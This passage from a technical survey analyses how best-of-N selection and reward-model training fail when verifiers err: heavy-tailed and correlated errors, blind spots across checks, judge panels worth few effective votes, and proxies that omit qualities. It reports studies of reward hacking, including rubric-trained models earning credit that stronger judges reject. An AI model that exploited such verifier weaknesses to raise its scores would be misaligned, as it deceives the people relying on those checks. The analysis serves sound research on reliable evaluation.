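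Heavy tails also change what averaging achieves. Suppose that each check's error exceeds a large value x with probability x^(−k). The average of m independent errors exceeds x mainly when one of them exceeds mx, which has probability

m × (mx)^(−k) = m^(1−k) × x^(−k).

Averaging leaves the power of x unchanged. With k = 3 and five checks, a given large error becomes 25 times rarer, so the fall begins at roughly 25 times the N. With normal errors, averaging five independent scores would have raised the crossover to its fifth power. The average's tail is also as heavy as the heaviest among its checks. If four of the five checks have light-tailed errors and one has heavy-tailed errors, the average still has a heavy tail, 125 times thinner than that one check's.

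Taking the minimum works much better in this case. The minimum is too high only if every check overrates the output at once, which has probability x^(−km) if the errors are independent, so each extra check makes the tail lighter. This may be one reason Coste and colleagues saw overoptimisation with averaging but not with the minimum, although they did not measure the tails of their reward models' errors.

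### When errors depend on quality

If the verifier's error is independent of quality, strong selection may not improve the average output, but it cannot make it worse than a random draw. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a verifier's errors usually depend on the kind of output. For example, a judge may assess ordinary arguments accurately but accept a wrong argument written to persuade.

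Dependence between error and quality can also make a more accurate verifier select worse outputs. Suppose that quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the verifier adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2. True quality then rises without limit as N grows, and averages about 1.4 for the best of 1,000. Now suppose that a developer removes the error for outputs with quality above 1 or below −1. The verifier is more accurate, but only outputs with quality between −1 and 1 still have errors large enough to reach the highest scores, so true quality can no longer exceed 1 under strong selection.

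El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which true quality falls without limit as selection gets stronger. The verifier's error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so a developer who checked only the mean and variance would see nothing wrong. But the worst outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors, so strong selection favours them because they are the most likely to be enormously overestimated.

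Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Quality approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative among the top outputs |
| Benign | Quality approaches its maximum, but the proxy stops being informative among the top outputs |
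| Weak | Quality stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Quality approaches its minimum |

Under this classification, the fall towards zero that Yano and colleagues describe is a strong effect, and the ceiling in the accept-or-reject form is a weak one. A rise in quality followed by a fall back to the level of a random draw is also a weak effect. The classification therefore does not separate levelling off from falling, because it depends only on where quality ends up.

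Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the effect of optimising the proxy is benign when quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than the error, whatever the correlation between them. In their second case, the error has a heavy tail and large errors occur mostly on poor outputs, so quality approaches its minimum as N grows. A lighter tail makes quality fall faster in this case, because a very large error is then an even stronger sign of a poor output. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that a lighter tail need not help if the errors depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave combining several proxies to future work.

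### A robot controller with a two-part score

One experiment allows a more direct test, because the researchers could switch the verifier's errors on and off. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled a simulated robot with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision the model proposed N short sequences of movements, and a second copy of the simulator predicted what each would do over the next five control steps. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

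The score gave equal weight to safety and progress. The safety part fell from 0 towards −1 with the predicted number of rule violations, such as contact with an obstacle or a simulated human hand. The progress part ran from −1 to 1 and rewarded reaching for the object, grasping it, lifting it and moving it towards its goal. Khattar and colleagues introduced three kinds of error into the predictions: random noise of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. They then scored each selected action again with an accurate simulator and treated the result as the true reward.

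On a task of placing a red apple with position noise, the predicted reward kept rising between N = 5 and N = 50 while the true reward of the same actions fell. A group of obstacle-avoidance tasks showed a similar but smaller effect. Between N = 30 and N = 75, the predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the true reward fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and the number of attempts completed safely fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

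Across all 60 cases and all three kinds of error, however, increasing N from 1 to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and cut violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate verifier, the same increase brought safe completion to 49.8% and violations to 4.5%. Verifier errors therefore removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations, but did not make the average outcome worse than a single draw. Khattar and colleagues chose the groups with clear declines after seeing the results, and each task had only ten attempts per setting, so the results show that such declines can happen but not how often they do.

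The experiment is also relevant to widening the proxy. The safety score checks a separate property, but both parts of the total rely on the same prediction, so an error in an object's position can corrupt both. Using the same recorded decisions under position noise, Khattar and colleagues tested a stricter rule that first discards every action with a predicted violation and then picks the remaining action with the most progress. The number of selected actions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The larger pool contained more actions that looked safe and scored well but were unsafe, and no selection rule that uses only those predictions could have filtered them out.

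Two other remedies, softening the choice and refitting the weights of the two scores, had mixed results. With 75 candidates, softening the choice raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, but made little difference under position noise. Refitting the weights helped in some groups and hurt in others. Under position noise, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

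### Measuring which outcome to expect

The most useful measurement of a given verifier is its precision in narrow bands at the top of its score range. To measure this, a developer draws a large batch of outputs for each task, ranks them by score, labels those near the top, and compares the share of correct outputs in the top 10%, 1% and 0.1%. If the share rises as the band narrows, a larger N should keep helping. If the share stays steady, success will level off, and if it shrinks, success will fall.

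In the worked example with one score, the shares are 72%, 67% and 55%, so the coming fall is clear. With the average of two scores, they are 83%, 84% and 80%, and the fall shows up only in the narrowest band. Overall ranking accuracy, or a correlation across the whole batch, would not reveal the fall because both depend mostly on ordinary outputs. Comparing the means and spreads of correct and wrong outputs needs fewer labels near the top, but it assumes that the scores are close to normally distributed in the part of the range where that is hardest to confirm.

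The comparison has to use outputs for the same task. Scores are often higher on easy tasks, so pooling tasks makes a verifier look better at choosing among answers than it is. On the software issues Iyengar studied, a randomly chosen correct fix outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time across all issues, but only 75% of the time within the same issue.

Only the top of each batch needs labels, so the amount of labelling is manageable. With 10,000 outputs for a task, labelling the top 100 gives the precision of the top 1% to within about nine percentage points. The top 0.1% holds only ten outputs, so a developer would have to pool labels from many tasks to measure precision there. The result applies only up to an N somewhat below the batch size. If the verifier badly overrates one output in 100,000, a batch of 10,000 will usually contain none of these outputs, but a system that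 draws 100,000 will probably submit one.

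## Whether the checks accept the same wrong answers

A second check helps only by rejecting wrong outputs that the first one accepted. Its value therefore depends on how often it rejects those outputs, which can differ greatly from how often it rejects wrong outputs in general. In the earlier example with 30% correct outputs, a second check with independent errors raised the precision ceiling from 79.4% to 97.2%. If the second check always gave the same result as the first, the ceiling would stay at 79.4%.

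The formula in *Odds Law* covers only independent checks, and Aksu left partially correlated checks as an open problem. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, by Jiangang Han, gives a simple theory of them for systems in which every check must accept an answer.

### Why later checks remove fewer wrong outputs

In Han's model, each wrong output has its own probability, α, of passing a check. An obvious mistake might have an α of 0.02 and a subtle one an α of 0.9. The checks' verdicts on a given output are otherwise independent, so the output passes all k checks with probability α^k. The share of all wrong outputs that pass is

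m_k = average of α^k.

If the checks accept every correct output, the odds that an accepted output is correct are

p/(1 − p) × 1/m_k.

When every wrong output has the same α, this is the *Odds Law* formula. When α varies around the same average, m_k is larger. Suppose half of the wrong outputs have an α of 0.6 and the other half an α of zero. One check accepts 30% of wrong outputs, but a second accepts 60% of those, so 18% pass both. Independent checks with the same average would accept only 9%.

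Each check removes mostly the wrong outputs that are easy to reject, so the ones that remain are harder for the next check to reject. After j checks, the number of remaining wrong outputs with a given acceptance probability α is proportional to the original number times α^j.

In Han's main example, as in an earlier one, half of the outputs are correct, and the checks accept every correct output and, on average, 30% of wrong ones. Here α follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and two checks' verdicts on a wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. The table applies the model to 1,000 outputs.

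| Number of checks | Share of remaining wrong outputs that the last check accepts | Wrong outputs left | Correct share | Correct share if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 77 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 48 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 25 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 9 | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

A developer who measured one check and assumed the checks were independent would expect ten checks to leave about six wrong outputs per million accepted, but the model predicts about 18,000.

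Failure falls as a power of the number of checks because of the outputs with α close to 1. When k is large, α^k is roughly e^(−k(1 − α)), so an output is likely to survive only if 1 − α is no larger than about 1/k. If the density of α near 1 is proportional to (1 − α)^(b−1), the share of wrong outputs in that range shrinks in proportion to

k^(−b).

A larger b means that fewer wrong outputs pass nearly every check. In the example, b is about 1.6, so each doubling of the number of checks eventually cuts the number of remaining wrong outputs to about a third. Reaching 99.9% correct takes about 65 checks, compared with six if the checks were independent.

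### A blind spot that no check removes

The outlook is worse if some wrong outputs pass every check. When a share w of wrong outputs has an α of exactly 1, m_k can never fall below w. Checks that never reject a correct output then raise precision towards

p / (p + (1 − p)w),

and no number of them can exceed it. With half of the outputs correct and a 10% blind spot, the limit is 91%.

Real checks also reject some correct outputs, so they may not approach this limit. Suppose that in the example with 30% correct outputs, 5% of wrong outputs pass every check. The other wrong outputs must then pass each check about 5.3% of the time to keep the average false-accept rate at 10%. Suppose also that the checks are otherwise independent, that each accepts 90% of correct outputs, and that an output is accepted only if it passes every check.

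| Number of checks | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Precision ceiling | Ceiling with independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 5.0% | 86.2% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 5.0% | 83.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 5.0% | 74.9% | Over 99.9% |

The second check removes nearly all the wrong outputs that any check in this family can catch. The third accepts 90% of the correct outputs that reach it and 95% of the wrong ones, so it lowers precision. Precision is lower with eight checks than with one.

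A less accurate check can help more if its errors are independent of the first check's. One that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones would raise the ceiling to 92.0%, even though its false-accept rate is three times as high. In this example, an independent check could accept just over half of wrong outputs and still be as useful as a second check with the same blind spot.

Success also depends on how the system combines the checks' results. If it accepts an output when at least six of ten checks do, the ceiling is 89.5%, because the majority rarely rejects a correct output. Some systems instead submit the output that the most checks accept. This loses the benefit of majority voting when N is large, because some output will then pass all ten checks. In this example, success peaks at about 79% near N = 9 and then falls towards 75%, the ceiling when all ten checks must accept.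 A blind spot can therefore cause overoptimisation even when each check only accepts or rejects.

### When another check does harm

When every check must accept an output, adding a check raises precision only if, among the outputs that passed the earlier checks, it accepts correct ones more often than wrong ones. Han works out what this implies when correct outputs also vary in how often checks accept them, for instance because checks tend to reject unusual but valid code. As the number of checks grows, precision can keep rising, level off, or peak and then fall towards zero, depending on whether correct or wrong outputs include more that nearly every check accepts.

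In Han's example of precision falling as checks are added, half of the outputs are correct, and the average check accepts 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. The first check raises precision from 50% to 69%, and precision peaks at 78.7% with five checks. The sixth check accepts 76.5% of the remaining correct outputs but 77.7% of the remaining wrong ones, so precision starts to fall, and by 20 checks it is down to 62.3%. A developer who assumed the checks were independent would have expected nearly 100%.

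Han is too optimistic in suggesting that a system can avoid this harm by drawing new outputs until one passes, because a false rejection then only leads to another draw. Under Iyengar's success formula, redrawing lets the system answer more often but does not raise the precision ceiling.

All of Han's tests use simulated verdicts. In one, Han fitted the model to eight verdicts on each of 4,000 outputs and predicted 95.4% precision after five checks; the true value was 95.3%. The simulated outputs followed the model's assumptions, so this result shows that the estimation method works but not that real checks satisfy those assumptions.

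The simulations also show that a developer could estimate the correlation from two verdicts on each of many wrong outputs, but would need far more verdicts per output to find a blind spot. With five verdicts per output, Han could barely distinguish a group that always passes from one that passes 97% of the time, but with 50 the difference was clear. This difference may hardly matter in practice, since removing half of the 97% group would take about 23 checks.

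### When a majority vote lowers precision

A majority vote is more forgiving than requiring every judge to accept, but shared errors can make it worse than a single judge. Iyengar gives the exact condition. Let T_k and F_k be the probabilities that a majority of k judge calls accepts a correct and a wrong output. The earlier precision formula applies with these in place of t and f, so moving from one call to k lowers the ceiling exactly when

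F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

or in words, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

Suppose that 60% of wrong outputs each have a 75% chance of passing a judge call, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single call accepts 47% of wrong outputs. A majority vote over many calls accepts 60%, because it accepts every output that passes more often than not. If judges always accept 90% of correct outputs and always reject the other 10%, voting leaves the true-accept rate at 90%. With a generator that is right 40% of the time, voting then lowers the ceiling from 56.1% to 50.0%. If every correct output instead has a 60% chance of passing a call, voting accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46.0% to 52.6% despite the extra false acceptances.

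Iyengar tested the condition on the same eight language-model judges, using Llama 3.1 70B's answers to questions from MATH-500 and GPQA. Of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers, a third passed at least six judges. If the judges had accepted wrong answers independently, each at the average rate, about 15% would have passed that many.

To simulate repeated checking, Iyengar sent each call to a randomly chosen judge and compared one call with a majority of nine.

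| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Questions on which the precision ceiling fell or rose | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |
| Change in success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the overall rates meet the condition for harm, but the average ceiling across questions barely changed, so the extra judge calls were mostly useless rather than harmful. On GPQA, the extra calls helped, and the gain grew from 1.2 points at N = 4 to 4.8 points at N = 64. The same judges can therefore share most of their errors on one set of questions and correct each other on another.

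Extra judge calls also use up budget that could go to generating more outputs. When Iyengar counted a judge call and an output equally against the budget, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best allocation on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Using at most one call fell only 0.1 points short on MATH-500 but 2.6 on GPQA. Average error rates were a poor guide to how many calls to use, because the judges' accuracy depended on how hard the question was. A forecast based on averages predicted a gain of 10 points on GPQA at N = 64, about twice the actual gain.

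### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors across nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tests used ChaosNLI, a collection of short reasoning questions each labelled by 100 people. In MNLI and SNLI, two of its datasets, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, its third, the judge picks the likelier explanation of an event. The fourth test used pairs of answers from RewardBench. Kohli drew 1,000 items for each test and recorded which judges got each one wrong.

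If the errors of k judges have an average correlation r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. This is the same expression that limited the benefit of averaging scores in the previous section. On MNLI the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
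|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Agreement among the judges was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared. On MNLI, the judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from their agreement, closed at most 11% of the gap to the prediction for independent judges.

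Some of the overlap could come from items that are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the overlap.

The labels are a more serious concern because they record what most people chose, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. Some of the judges' shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable answers. But even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth four to six.

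These results concern classification, not the choice among N generated answers. They do not show that every combination fails, since Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system beat its best single check, on harder questions and with a much larger mix of reward models and judges. A panel can still be a sensible choice for a developer who has no labelled examples, because finding the best single judge requires them.

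### Checks that disagree leave cases undecided

Checks that have less in common disagree more often, so the system needs a way to handle disagreement. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of verifiers, with about five calls per case. The verifiers in one set had shown little dependence on each other in earlier measurements, while those in the other shared a source of error. The system decided a case only when the verdicts agreed strongly enough, and otherwise left it undecided.

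| Result per 1,000 cases | Low-dependence checks | Checks with a common source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Decided correctly | 540 | 678 |
| Decided wrongly | 48 | 227 |
| Undecided | 413 | 95 |
| Accuracy on decided cases | 91.9% | 74.9% |

The low-dependence checks made about a fifth as many wrong decisions, but they also made fewer correct ones, because they left 41.3% of cases undecided. When the system had to decide every case, their average accuracy across the two classes was still higher, at 80.2% compared with 72.2%. In best-of-N selection, an undecided output requires another draw, so low-dependence checks are most useful when drawing takes little compute and wrong answers have serious consequences.

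Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of shared errors in a synthetic test. They took a repeating pattern of yes-or-no labels and made five copies, each wrong about 35% of the time. When the copies' errors were independent, a majority vote was 11 percentage points more accurate than one copy. As they increased the share of cases in which all five copies had the same value, the gain shrank steadily, reaching zero when the copies were identical. Each copy's error rate barely changed throughout.

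They also compared pairs of checks. Repeats of the same model shared 78% of their errors, variants from the same family shared 54%, and models from different families shared 32%. These figures need independent confirmation because the same table shows both agreement and disagreement between checks rising as the pairs become less similar.

### Why ensembles of reward models kept shared errors

Researchers had already met this problem with reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked whether it matters at which stage of training the members of an ensemble start to differ. They pretrained a T5 language model five times, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million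 to 3 billion parameters. They tested best-of-N selection on two tasks, writing summaries and writing helpful replies, and used human preference data to train the reward models for both.

The 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different outputs from the same 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate each other's top-scoring outputs, which suggests that much of their error came from pretraining.

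Ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds therefore worked better than ensembles that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. In the summarisation test with the largest reward models, an even larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the generator's ordinary output. It scored the selected summary above the ordinary output 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with the pretraining ensemble.

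Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found them by using the ensembles to train generators with reinforcement learning, which changes outputs much more than best-of-N selection does at the N they tested (at most 64). About half of the trained assistant's replies were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither averaging the scores nor penalising disagreement could detect them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline cases but can all make the same mistake on outputs far from their training data.

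Coste and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion two months earlier. They claimed that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-N selection, but only reduce it in reinforcement learning. The two experiments also measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and judge the results, so any bias in it, such as higher scores for long answers, counted as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences, and they found more overoptimisation when they replaced their main evaluator with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data.

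The results are therefore compatible. Cautious ensembles can correct errors that differ between members, and Coste and colleagues' experiment contained many such errors, especially when random label noise was added. Neither paper tested best-of-N selection against human judgement at very large N, where errors shared by every member would do the most damage. Much of the later work reduced the computation ensembles need instead of making their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which the members share one underlying model and differ only in a small added part, so they all have the same pretraining.

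### Ways to make checks less alike

Changing how a developer asks the question seems to do little. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature all left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.9.

Evidence is mixed on whether using judges from different model families reduces shared errors. Hu and colleagues found much less overlap across families, but on MNLI Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family lowered the panel to 1.9 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. The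 gap between within-family and cross-family correlations was larger on RewardBench, so the benefit may depend on the task. Using a checker other than the generator may also help. Han cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own answers but caught the same errors when the text came from elsewhere.

Unlike reading a program, running it tests only what it does, so a convincing explanation cannot help a wrong program pass. Tests worked well on most of the CodeContests problems that Iyengar studied, but a few problems had weak tests that let wrong programs pass, and running the same tests again would not catch those programs. Iyengar did not measure whether language-model judges accept the same wrong programs as the tests, which a developer would need to know before combining the two.

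A simple rule-based checker's errors can be correlated across answers to the same question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied programs that compare a model's final answer with the expected one. Across nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers to the same mathematics question, a checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within each group, so eight answers gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Errors clustered strongly for answers containing square roots and not at all for answers with units. If a checker cannot read a correct answer in one form, drawing more answers in that form will not help. Xin notes that some of the clustering may come from the difficulty of the question.

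The argument for proof checking is the strongest, because a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, whether or not a language model would accept it. The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match the user's question, and if a language model translates the question, its errors could overlap with the generator's. Han recommends using tools and outside evidence to make checks less alike, but does not test them. Neither Kohli nor Hu and colleagues included a proof checker, so there is no comparable measurement of how much one would add to a panel of judges.

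Because a check's origin doesn't reliably predict whether it will accept the same wrong answers as other checks, Hu and colleagues choose each new check by how much information its verdict would add to those they already have. They estimate this from labelled examples and stop when no remaining check would add enough to justify another call. With the same total number of calls, this policy reached an average accuracy of 65.4%, compared with 63.8% for always making five calls per case and 60.5% for making one call per case on more cases.

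A developer can apply the same idea without that system by collecting wrong outputs that the current checks accept and running the candidate check on them. With 100 such outputs, the measured acceptance rate is accurate to within about ten percentage points. In the blind-spot example, a second check of the same kind would accept 53% of the wrong outputs that pass the first, and a third would accept 95% of those that pass both, even though each check accepts only 10% of wrong outputs overall.

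## Whether added checks cover what the proxy leaves out

A check can detect only the faults it tests for. The panels and ensembles in the previous section mostly judged a single property, usually correctness, and were weak because their members made the same mistakes. When users care about several properties, a verifier can also fail because no check covers one of them.

A language-model judge might mark replies to medical questions against a rubric, which is a list of criteria it checks one at a time. One criterion might require the reply to list the symptoms that need urgent care. If the judge credits a reply that lists only half of them, it has misapplied the criterion, and a better judge could correct the error. But if the rubric has no criterion about length, even a perfect judge could give full marks to a reply that buries the urgent advice under pages of other material.

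Two comparisons help separate judge errors from gaps in the rubric. If a stronger judge using the same rubric rejects criteria that the first judge credited, the first judge was probably wrong. If strong judges prefer one output with the rubric and the other without it, the rubric probably leaves something out.

### A model of omitted qualities

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a proxy that leaves out some of what a person values. The person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the proxy rewards only J of them (J < L). The attributes draw on shared resources, so only some combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. An optimiser gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

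Under their first theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it, use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute and raise the proxy further. The theorem requires only that the proxy rises continuously with each listed attribute and that resource use rises continuously with every attribute.

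Ending at the floor is not always harmful, because the gains in the listed attributes may be worth more. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the set of states that are feasible when the floors are ignored and at least that good must be compact, which here means that it contains its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails without compactness.

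Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Suppose utilities and costs add up across attributes, and the cost of a further unit never becomes negligible. Compactness then holds if each attribute's sensitivity approaches zero, without ever increasing, as the attribute grows.

### Adding one quality at a time

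Suppose a writer has six units of effort to divide among an answer's accuracy, completeness and concision. A quality at level x has a shortfall of 2^(−x), so each extra unit of effort halves it. True quality is higher when the total shortfall is lower. Levels can drop below zero, down to a floor, which frees effort for the other qualities. The writer starts at level 1 on all three, with a total shortfall of 1.5, and then minimises the shortfall of only the listed qualities.

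| Qualities listed | Final levels with a floor of 0 | Total shortfall, floor of 0 | Floor of −2 | Floor of −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6, 0, 0 | 2.02 | 8.00 | 32.00 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 3, 3, 0 | 1.25 | 4.13 | 16.06 |
| All three | 2, 2, 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Listing two qualities is enough to improve on the starting point when the floor is 0. When the floor is lower, adding completeness to the list halves the shortfall, but the answer is still far worse than at the start. Concision accounts for 16 of the remaining shortfall of 16.06. The theorem would also apply to a proxy that covered 19 of 20 qualities, because the loss depends on how far the omitted quality can fall.

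Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy's only fault is leaving qualities out. Without that assumption, even a proxy that lists every quality can fail. Suppose that the proxy is 1.1 times the accuracy level plus the other two levels. A unit of effort then always raises the proxy most when it goes to accuracy, so the writer ends with accuracy at 6 and the other two qualities at 0, as if accuracy were the only quality listed. More generally, for any achievable state in which no quality can rise without another falling, some proxy that rewards every quality will rank that state first, however poor a compromise it is. Developers therefore need roughly the right trade-offs between qualities as well as a full list.

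### Two remedies and their costs

The first remedy lets the objective refer to the full state, including attributes the proxy does not reward, so the optimiser can hold them constant. In the example, a writer who maximises accuracy without lowering the other two levels ends at 4, 1 and 1, with a shortfall of 1.06. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

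The second remedy is to update the proxy repeatedly. This alone does not guarantee that true utility improves, because an optimiser might greatly reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before anyone could react. The paper therefore assumes an efficient optimiser, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as needed to raise listed ones. If the proxy lists the J most sensitive attributes, small changes then improve true utility. The person has to update the list before the state moves too far.

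Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If each new proxy lists the most and least sensitive attributes and the optimiser holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best achievable state. For example, the writer can start from levels 6, 0 and 0 and use proxies that list no more than two attributes each. Rebalancing accuracy and completeness lowers the shortfall from 2.02 to 1.25. Rebalancing accuracy and concision then lowers it to 0.83, and rebalancing completeness and concision lowers it to 0.77, close to the minimum of 0.75.

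In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth doubts that people could choose the right attributes in practice. They would have to measure all the attributes and know how much each one contributes to true utility, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests optimising until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to build a better proxy. This is less demanding because it requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, but it may never reach the best state.

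Neth also rejects the compactness condition for two reasons. The condition does not show that optimisation makes things worse than they were, because the floors may be high enough to prevent that, as with two listed qualities and a floor of 0. It also excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can clearly fail under such functions too. This second objection matters for best-of-N selection because true quality there is often the probability of a correct answer or a rating on a fixed scale, and the theorem on unlimited loss does not apply to such measures.

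In place of compactness, Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current state. Full optimisation must then end in a loss. If the writer had started at levels 2, 2 and 1, the shortfall would have been 1.0. No feasible answer with concision at 0 has a shortfall below 1.25, so fully optimising accuracy and completeness would make the answer worse. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires every best state to keep some omitted attribute above its floor. It implies only that optimising the proxy misses the best outcome. Both conditions concern the final state, so neither shows how soon a loss begins.

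### Selecting from a fixed pool

Best-of-N selection only chooses among outputs the generator has already written and cannot move effort from one quality to another, so a quality the proxy omits suffers only if it tends to be lower in high-scoring outputs. Suppose the proxy score and an omitted quality are jointly normal with correlation r. Selection then changes the omitted quality, on average, by r times the expected highest score, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. At N = 100, the highest score averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the omitted quality falls by an average of 0.75 standard deviations if r is −0.3, stays the same if r is zero, and rises if r is positive.

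Adding a check can still do harm. Suppose accuracy, completeness and concision matter equally and have equal variance. Accuracy is independent of the other two, while completeness and concision have a correlation of −0.8 because fuller answers tend to be longer. If the qualities are normally distributed and those listed are measured perfectly, the total gain in true quality at N = 100 is as follows.

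| Qualities in the score | Gain over a single draw, in standard deviations of one quality |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.5 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 2.1 |
| All three | 3.0 |

In the second row, accuracy and completeness each rise by 1.8, but concision falls by 1.4. The new check perfectly measures something users want, yet adding it makes selection worse until a third check covers concision.

In this model, all three gains keep growing with N. True quality rises and then falls only if the trade-off becomes steeper among the highest-scoring outputs.

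A fixed generator also limits the damage an omission can do. If a flaw appears in one output in 10,000, a system that draws 100 will submit an output with that flaw at most 1% of the time, even if the verifier always ranks it first. Training the generator on the same proxy has no such limit, because it can make the flaw more common.

### Better judges applying the same rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both kinds of failure in models trained on rubric scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The training scores came from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers with the same rubrics.

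Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the importance-weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The stronger judge therefore reduced exploitation but did not end it. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, such as marking a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only some of its requirements.

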